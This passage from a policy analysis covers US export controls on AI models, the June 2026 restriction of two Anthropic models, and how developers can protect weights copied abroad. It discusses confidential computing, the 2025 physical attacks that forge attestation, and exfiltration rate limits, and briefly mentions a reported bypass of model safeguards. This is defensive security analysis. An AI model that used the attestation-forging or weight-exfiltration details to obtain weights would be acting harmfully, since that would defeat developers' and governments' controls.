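Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little practical impact because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. But a developer that copied a covered model abroad in this period was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce. On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified that the promise did not cover advanced chips for companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the companies were located elsewhere.

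### The June 2026 letters

Two weeks later the government restricted two models without relying on the Diffusion Rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly warned senior officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Without those safeguards, the models could find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

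On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement also covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

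The license requirement applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users worldwide the same day. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could not keep serving only Americans.

A second letter, on June 26, exempted certain "trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5, the version for general use.

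The department withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

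When a foreign ministry's security team tests software for flaws, it may trigger the same alarms as an attacker. The ministry should therefore ask Anthropic what it would report under the reporting commitment and whether it would tell the customer.

Running the models in London would not have kept them available to British users, who would still have been foreign persons. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". The US government could also restrict access without a license requirement. In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

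### Why lawyers were surprised

Mayer Brown considers the letter novel in two main ways. The Diffusion Rule had controlled weights, while the letter appeared to control the model itself as "technology". US law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item.

The letter also treated remote use as an export. BIS had taken the opposite position in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. Under the established view, a company could let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a license key or controlled technology. For example, a foreign hospital that sends a prompt to a server in Virginia receives an answer but not the weights.

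One security argument for the government's approach is that a rule covering only copies of the weights would miss much of the danger, because someone who wants to break into a computer network needs a model's help but not its weights. Whether existing law allows the broader approach is a separate question. The letter relied partly on the department's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on a rule about military intelligence services in specified countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for concern about those services but no precedent for using the rule to require licenses for every foreign person in the world.

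Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act when the letter arrived. It would authorize BIS to regulate remote access to items under its control. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today. The bill is weaker evidence of that than the three advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes write a power into law only to settle doubts about it.

Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned with these models' ability to produce cyberattacks and did not mean to claim authority over AI models in general. A model sold only as an office assistant would then be unlikely to face restrictions. But frontier developers usually sell one model for many purposes, and the shutdown of Fable 5 stopped customers from using it to draft legal documents as well as to find software flaws.

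A developer that serves a model remotely avoids export controls on copies of the weights, but would still be subject to controls on the model's use. Methods that hide a customer's data can make controls on use harder to obey, since a future license might require the developer to know who is using the model and for what.

### The law in December 2026

BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, including the license requirement for weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, which took effect the same day and is open for comment until January 19, 2027. The new rule does not replace the control on weights. Sanctions, lists of restricted parties and rules about military uses still apply.

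The table compares the position of a covered closed model at three points. The middle column applies only to the two Anthropic models.

| Arrangement | License under the Diffusion Rule as written | License under the letter of June 12, 2026 | License specific to the model in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in Virginia, remote use from Dubai | No | Yes | No, unless BIS sends a new letter |
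| Copy in Dubai with an American operator | No, if the data center meets the security standards | Yes | No, unless BIS sends a new letter |
| Copy in Dubai with an Emirati operator | Yes, and BIS would normally refuse | Yes | No, unless BIS sends a new letter |

The new rule mainly covers chips, and chip controls can still prevent a local deployment. It restores license requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It also adds requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but these exclude qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier than a Brazilian one to equip a data center in São Paulo, even though both could receive the same weights.

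The rule also requires a license for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data center providing large amounts of computing to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 high-end GPUs by the conversion Perkins Coie used in early 2025, or fewer of today's faster ones. The requirement can also apply if a data center changes its customers later, so a developer that rents space for its model should ask who else uses the data center's chips.

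The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's target as remote access to chips and servers. According to Wiley's alert, the rule narrows the old position on remote access without fully overturning it. Ordinary remote use of an American model is therefore still possible without a license, but BIS has shown that it may treat such use as an export when it is worried enough about a model.

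The Remote Access Security Act was still pending at the end of June, so a developer should check its progress before relying on the older opinions. Two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, on June 26, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

A court could also settle whether remote use is an export. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose Canadian programmers lost access to Anthropic's models, sued the government on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the June 12 order, arguing in part that the order exceeded the department's legal authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose them.

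BIS could publish a general control instead of writing to one company at a time. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category that the regulations already have for newly controlled items. Developers would then at least know which technical characteristics trigger a license requirement.

### Questions before copying weights abroad

A developer should answer these questions for each copy and ask them again whenever the arrangement changes.

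1. Does any control apply to this model today? The published regulations are not enough, because BIS can impose a requirement by letter. The developer should also check any commitments it has made to the government.
2. Which movements will the service involve? Backups, repairs and a change of operator can each be a re-export or an in-country transfer, even if the first export was lawful.
3. Who will hold the weights, and who owns that company? The answer should include the ultimate parent, since several US rules depend on where it has its headquarters.
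4. Which people can reach the weights or use the model? The list should cover the developer's foreign staff as well as the customer's users, including any who reach the model through another company.
5. Does the data center have the licenses it needs for its chips, and could another tenant's business create a new license requirement?
6. Can the developer stop the service quickly if its government orders it to? In June 2026, Anthropic had less than a day. A contract that promises uninterrupted service should say what happens in this case, and the developer should check whether local law lets it comply, since the EU's proposed level 2 may not.
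7. What happens to the copy after a shutdown? Turning off access may satisfy an order while leaving the weights in a foreign building, where someone could still steal them. The developer and the customer should agree beforehand who may delete the copy and how the developer can confirm that it is gone.

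## Limiting exposure when a copy must go

Suppose a hospital in Dubai needs a local model, no exception to the health data law applies, and American export rules allow the developer to send one. Someone could steal, seize or destroy each additional copy of the weights. The developer can still choose which model to send, where to put it, who runs the machines and how the hardware protects the weights.

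### What another site adds

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists four risks: theft or sabotage, the host country's legal powers, dependence on the host, and physical danger. It is the first paper in a series and gives no probabilities. It focuses mainly on training and research sites, which hold more secrets than sites that only run the model for customers, though both hold the weights.

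A new data center has its own guards, technicians, network engineers and contractors, any of whom could be bribed or threatened. *Security Model*, the AI company Cohere's security documentation, explains that in a conventional service the company supplying the servers can read anything in the servers' memory. The researcher Konstantin Pilz, quoted in 2024 by Transformer, a publication about AI policy, said American intelligence agencies would also have more limited means to investigate and prevent theft abroad.

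The host country's courts and police also have authority over the data center. Brookings points out that governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws do not always suit American interests. For instance, a judge investigating fraud at a hospital might order the data center's local operator to hand over a server that also holds the developer's weights. The operator would probably obey, whatever its contract with the developer said.

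Brookings also warns that a host government gains leverage when leaving would be slow and expensive for the developer. This matters less for a small cluster that serves hospitals than for a huge training site, because the developer can shut the cluster down and still have its other copies of the weights.

Physical danger mostly threatens access to the model. If a missile destroys a server, a hospital that relies on it loses the model, though the developer still has a copy of the weights at home. An attack can also make the weights easier to steal, because soldiers, firefighters and repair crews may enter rooms that are normally closed to them.

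### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. Brookings adds that water from fire suppression systems caused further damage. Fortune (2026) reported outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

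The damage has taken far longer to fix than an ordinary outage. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In September it told customers to move their data to other regions and gave no date for recovery (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). AWS's documentation still lists models that run in the UAE, so a hospital there should ask whether the region can take on new work before relying on one of those models.

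Cloud companies normally spread each region over several data centers so that if one fails, the others can take over. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this did not work in March because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, the first phase of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, as a potential target. The UAE is now rethinking the campus. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the government will probably spread the later phases over several sites and may put some of them underground. One attack would then do less damage, but if every site ran the same closed model, more buildings would hold its weights.

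### Whether regulators relaxed the residency rules

Financial institutions in the UAE normally have to store and process sensitive information in the country. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported on March 10 that the central bank had relaxed this rule by issuing short-term certificates that allowed banks to move some data abroad. No other Gulf country had taken a similar step by then. Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities* mentions India and Singapore as the preferred destinations for companies that the outage affected.

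Unlock Blockchain, a trade publication that spoke to bank executives, described the permission as case by case, limited to backup systems, and not a permanent change of policy. Such a permission may not cover sending prompts to a foreign model. A bank could ask the central bank in advance whether it would approve remote inference in an emergency. If it would, the developer might not need to place a second copy in the country as a backup.

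Hospitals do not appear to have received similar relief. The law firm Hadef & Partners warned companies considering a move abroad during the crisis that the health data law and its fines still applied. The firm also described a stricter standard for health care providers licensed in Abu Dhabi, which forbids them to send health information abroad, even encrypted or anonymized. Redaction and homomorphic encryption would therefore not help a hospital in Abu Dhabi use a model abroad.

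The strikes do not seem to have started a broader retreat from localization. In late October, Gulf Times' *Data residency rules reshape payment technology in Qatar and the Gulf* (2026) still described data rules across the region as tightening. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, opposes moving AI work out of the Gulf. Developers serving the region should expect demands for local copies to continue, despite the danger to the buildings that house them.

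### RAND's advice to keep few copies

The advice to keep weights in few places usually comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They describe five levels of security, from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which would have to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

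At level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, a company keeps its weights in a few centrally managed locations. Only 20 people can make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy. No outside service has access to the weights, and the machines that store them do not serve other organizations. RAND recommends limiting copies because thorough security at one site does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

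Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless very few people had access to them, while others thought so small a number was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's levels rest on expert judgment because few thefts are known.

Leading developers used to follow this advice more closely. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as stating in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models to anyone except Microsoft. Closed models now run in many countries and on several companies' clouds, so their developers rely more on securing each site and less on limiting the number of sites.

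RAND (2026) has since extended its framework to cover algorithms as well as weights. This matters for foreign sites because the software that runs a model can reveal how the developer designed the model and made it efficient. A developer could lose those secrets at a foreign site even if nobody copied the weights.

### The arithmetic of more copies

A thief needs to succeed at only one site. If each site has some yearly chance of losing the weights, and the sites are independent of one another, the chance that at least one loses them is:

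Chance of a loss = 1 − (chance that site 1 is safe × chance that site 2 is safe × …)

For three sites with a 1% chance each, this is 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody outside the companies has the data to estimate the real ones.

| Sites | Yearly chance of a loss if sites are independent | Possible range if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| One at 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Three at 1% | 3.0% | 1% to 3% |
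| Ten at 1% | 9.6% | 1% to 10% |
| Two at 1% and one at 10% | 11.8% | 10% to 12% |

In this example, one weak site is riskier than ten good ones. A developer with two secure sites should therefore worry more about how secure a third would be than about how many sites it has. The risk also grows over time, and ten independent sites, each with a 1% annual chance of loss, would have a 39.5% chance of at least one loss over five years.

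Real sites are unlikely to be independent. If they all run the same software, one flaw could expose every copy at once. If ten sites, each with a 1% chance of loss, are always lost together, the chance of any loss is still 1%. If losses never coincide, the individual chances add up to 10%. For the group with the weak site, the range between these two cases is narrow because that site accounts for most of the risk.

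The range assumes that adding a site leaves the others as safe as before, which may be wrong too. A thief who steals a password at the new site might use it to get into an old one, and the same security team has to watch more places. A determined attacker will also look for the weakest site.

Adding sites reduces the risk of a complete outage, because the service fails completely only if every site fails. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of a long outage in a given year. With two independent sites that can each handle all the work, the chance that both are down at the same time is at most 0.25%. But the second site raises the chance of losing the weights from 1% to about 2%. The strikes in March showed that neighboring sites can fail together, so a second site in the same region adds the full risk of theft but protects against outages less than this calculation suggests.

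### How confidential computing delivers the weights

Confidential computing, which hides a running program from the machine's own operator, can reduce the chance of theft at each site, and unlike homomorphic encryption it is fast enough for large models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer can use it to run a model in a data center that it does not trust. A typical delivery to Dubai would work like this:

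1. The developer encrypts the weights at home and sends the encrypted files to Dubai. The key stays at home.
2. A server in Dubai starts a protected environment, an area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. Its hardware records a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The hardware signs a report of those fingerprints with a key that only a genuine chip should have. This is called attestation.
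4. A computer at the developer's headquarters checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved software. A modified program would have a different fingerprint, and the developer would refuse to send the key.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key in a form that only this protected environment can open.
6. The environment decrypts the weights and passes them through an encrypted channel to the accelerator, which decrypts them again in its own protected memory.
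7. The hospital's prompts arrive encrypted, and the answers leave encrypted.

Both the ordinary processor and the accelerator need protection. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that in a typical setup with NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, the processor that directs the accelerator also handles unencrypted prompts and weights. In another design, only the accelerator can decrypt the key, and the processor passes along data it cannot read.

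The steps repeat whenever a server restarts, so the developer can stop the service by withholding the key. This power conflicts with the EU's proposed level 2.

### What stays readable, and to whom

The approved software and the chip can read the weights and the prompts inside the protected environment. The data center's operator has the encrypted files, can see when messages arrive and how long they are, and can switch the machine off. If a judge in Dubai ordered the operator's staff to hand over the weights, they could hand over only encrypted files, though the judge could still seize the machines.

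The developer cannot automatically see the hospital's prompts, but it usually writes the software that reads them and could include code that sends them back to itself. Attestation proves which program is running but does not prove that the program is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting customers audit how the software handles their data. Without an audit, the hospital has to trust the developer, but audits are difficult if the developer keeps its code secret. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that outsiders have trouble verifying the privacy of Google's Private AI Compute, a service built on similar hardware.

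The protection also covers only the running copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an insecure backup, which would expose the weights however well the running copy was protected. Customers can still question the model at length and train an imitation on its answers.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the same protections guard both the model weights and users' questions against theft. Stronger hardware therefore benefits both the developer and the hospital. The post puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will offer private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70%.

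### Speed and availability

The slowdown is small. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on an H100, and the loss shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests. Most of the extra work is encrypting data sent between the CPU and the GPU. The weights are sent only once, when the service starts, and prompts and answers are small. At an 8% loss, a service that needed 64 accelerators would need about 70 to do the same work.

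That measurement does not cover a frontier model on dozens of GPUs, which also have to exchange partial results. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt those exchanges too, and the company advertises almost the same speed with protection as without it. A developer should test that claim on its own model before deciding how many chips to send.

In mid-2024, RAND called confidential computing "not production-ready" for protecting weights. Cloud companies have since started to sell it on GPUs. Google Cloud, for example, offers protected virtual machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000. But each of these GPUs has 96 GB of memory and Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 TB, so the product is better suited to smaller models.

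Accelerators differ in the protection they offer. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing when the post appeared, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them. A developer that uses chips from several makers would have to check each type.

### The physical attacks of 2025

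Confidential computing is weakest against someone who can open the server. In the fall of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used equipment connected between a server's processor and its memory, with parts costing about $50 to $1,000. The attacks bypassed protections in Intel and AMD processors, and two of them recovered secret keys that the hardware uses to sign attestation reports.

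An operator with such a key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. A developer in Virginia would see a valid report, release the decryption key for the weights and unknowingly hand over its model. TEE.fail showed that the problem could extend to NVIDIA's protected GPUs, which depend on the processor beside them. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

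These attacks require skill and time alone with the machine. Confidential computing still helps against hackers who break in over the network and administrators who misuse their passwords. It offers much less protection against a government that controls the building and can bring in specialists. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels call for hardware that also resists physical attacks.

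The developer can make such an attack harder by keeping a register of the exact machines it has approved and releasing keys only to those. It can also put cameras and tamper sensors on them and have its own staff present whenever someone opens a server.

### Gemini on customers' hardware

Google relies on confidential computing to run closed models on machines it does not own. In April 2025, it announced that it would offer Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud for customers' own buildings. Customers can buy the NVIDIA Blackwell systems that run Gemini from Google or another supplier, according to Google Cloud. They can choose a connected version or an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks.

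NVIDIA emphasizes that its chips protect the prompts a customer sends and the data the customer uses to adapt the model. According to IT-Online, NVIDIA also claims that the chips protect sensitive code in the Gemini models from unauthorized access. So the feature that keeps Google from reading the hospital's records is also supposed to keep the hospital from copying Google's model.

In April 2026 the American cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini on-premises through Google Distributed Cloud. TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) describes customers running it "within their own infrastructure in Cirrascale data centers". "On-premises" can therefore mean a provider's data center rather than the customer's own building, so a ministry should ask for the address where the model will run.

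In *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, Cirrascale's Dave Driggers described the arrangement as "completely outside of Google", with hardware that belongs to Cirrascale or the customer. The article is an anonymous repost, and Driggers was promoting a product, but his description fits Google's own statement that customers can buy the machines. Amazon is more cautious with Claude, because it installs and operates the equipment in customers' data centers itself.

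The air-gapped version weakens one of the developer's safeguards because a server without a connection cannot get a key from Google each time it starts. Someone has to bring the key to the site or leave it there in a secure device. Google then cannot withdraw the key remotely and may need the customer's cooperation to stop the service. This is an advantage for a ministry that fears a sudden shutdown like the one in June 2026, at least until the key or the license expires.

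Google evidently considers the risk acceptable for at least some customers. Its decision is weaker evidence of whether the weights would be safe if a hostile state had the server in its own laboratory.

### Microsoft's plans for G42

Microsoft faced the same problem before hardware was ready to encrypt weights during use. In April 2024 it agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, in a deal that could eventually have put advanced chips and model weights in G42's data centers. The following month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that this kind of encryption was at least a year away.

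As an alternative, Smith described a "vault within a vault", in which Microsoft would physically separate the part of a data center holding the chips and weights and restrict entry to it. Such a room protects against thieves in the building, and the 2025 attacks suggest that it is still useful alongside protected chips. But it would not stop the host government, whose police can enter it.

The deal also relied on political conditions. Transformer reported that G42 had promised to cut its ties to Chinese suppliers, and that in September 2024 Microsoft still lacked licenses to ship some of the parts.

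Smith's estimate was about right. Google announced Gemini for customers' hardware, with confidential computing, 11 months after the interview.

### Sending less, to fewer places

The developer can also send an older or smaller model, as OpenAI's list for the UAE does in effect, so that a thief would gain less. A thief gains little from stealing a closed model if a free open-weight one is about as good. A smaller model also needs fewer accelerators. The hospital gets worse answers, which may not matter for summaries but could for difficult diagnoses. The developer should delete the old copy when it sends a new one, since otherwise the number of copies grows with every update.

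If ten countries each host a site with an independent 1% chance of losing the weights, the developer faces a 9.6% chance of at least one loss. Sharing one hub with the same 1% chance would reduce that risk to 1%. A hub that serves ten governments is a more attractive target for theft and missile attack than any one national site, so its chance of losing the weights may be higher than 1%, but it would have to reach 9.6% to cancel the benefit. An attack on the hub would also cut off all ten countries.

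Fewer outsiders have access to the weights when the developer runs the site. Brookings notes that the risks also depend on whether the site's operator is an American or a foreign company. But the developer's employees are still subject to local law, and a court could order them to cooperate. Customers who want operational sovereignty may also reject the arrangement.

Another option is to limit outgoing data, which has little effect on users because text is so much smaller than weights. Suppose a cluster writes 100 million tokens an hour, or about 400 MB of text. If its hardware capped outgoing data at that rate, copying a 1 TB model would take 2,500 hours, or 104 days, compared with 80 seconds over an unrestricted 100-gigabit link. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less, because compressed or partial copies can still be useful. Copying a tenth would take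 about ten days. The limit gives the developer time to notice the theft if someone is watching. Experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether such limits work, and the limits don't stop anyone from carrying out a disk.

| Measure | Theft | Legal orders | Physical danger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Much harder over the network, less so for someone with the machine | Local staff have no readable copy to hand over | No effect | A few percent of speed, and a conflict with the proposed EU level 2 |
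| Older or smaller model | The thief gains less | The authorities gain less | No effect | Weaker answers |
| One hub | Fewer places to steal from | Fewer countries with authority | One attack can stop everyone's service | Each country's law must accept the hub |
| Developer-run site | Fewer outsiders with access | Staff are still subject to local orders | No effect | More staff, and less control for the customer |
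| Limit on outgoing data | Slower over the network | No effect | No effect | The limit has to rise with demand |

### The cost of idle local capacity

A local copy is expensive if few people use it, because accelerators cost almost the same whether they are busy or idle:

Cost per token = cost of the cluster per hour ÷ (maximum tokens per hour × share of capacity in use)

Suppose a country rents 64 accelerators at $5 an hour each. The cluster costs $320 an hour, or about $2.8 million a year. If it can generate 100 million tokens an hour and is always busy, a million tokens cost $3.20. At 10% use, they cost $32. This tenfold ratio does not depend on the example prices, but the real ratio is slightly lower because idle chips use less electricity.

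A cluster that serves only one country's hospitals is likely to get little use. Even if staff keep it fully busy during a 40-hour work week, they use it for less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours. The country also has to buy enough capacity for the busiest hour. Global services have less of this problem because customers in other time zones use the chips at night.

Hospitals can use more of a cluster's capacity by running non-urgent work overnight, such as coding old records for billing. A hub shared by several countries helps more. If six countries that each need 10% of a cluster share one, it runs at 60% and a million tokens cost about $5.30, provided their combined peak demand stays within its capacity. A backup cluster doubles the cost, and if the law forbids processing abroad even in an emergency, the backup must also be in the country and hold another copy of the weights.

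Renting out the spare capacity would also earn money, but it would put other organizations' software on machines that hold the weights. RAND advises against sharing such machines. Selling access to the model is safer, because new customers would send prompts to the developer's software without running their own programs on the cluster.
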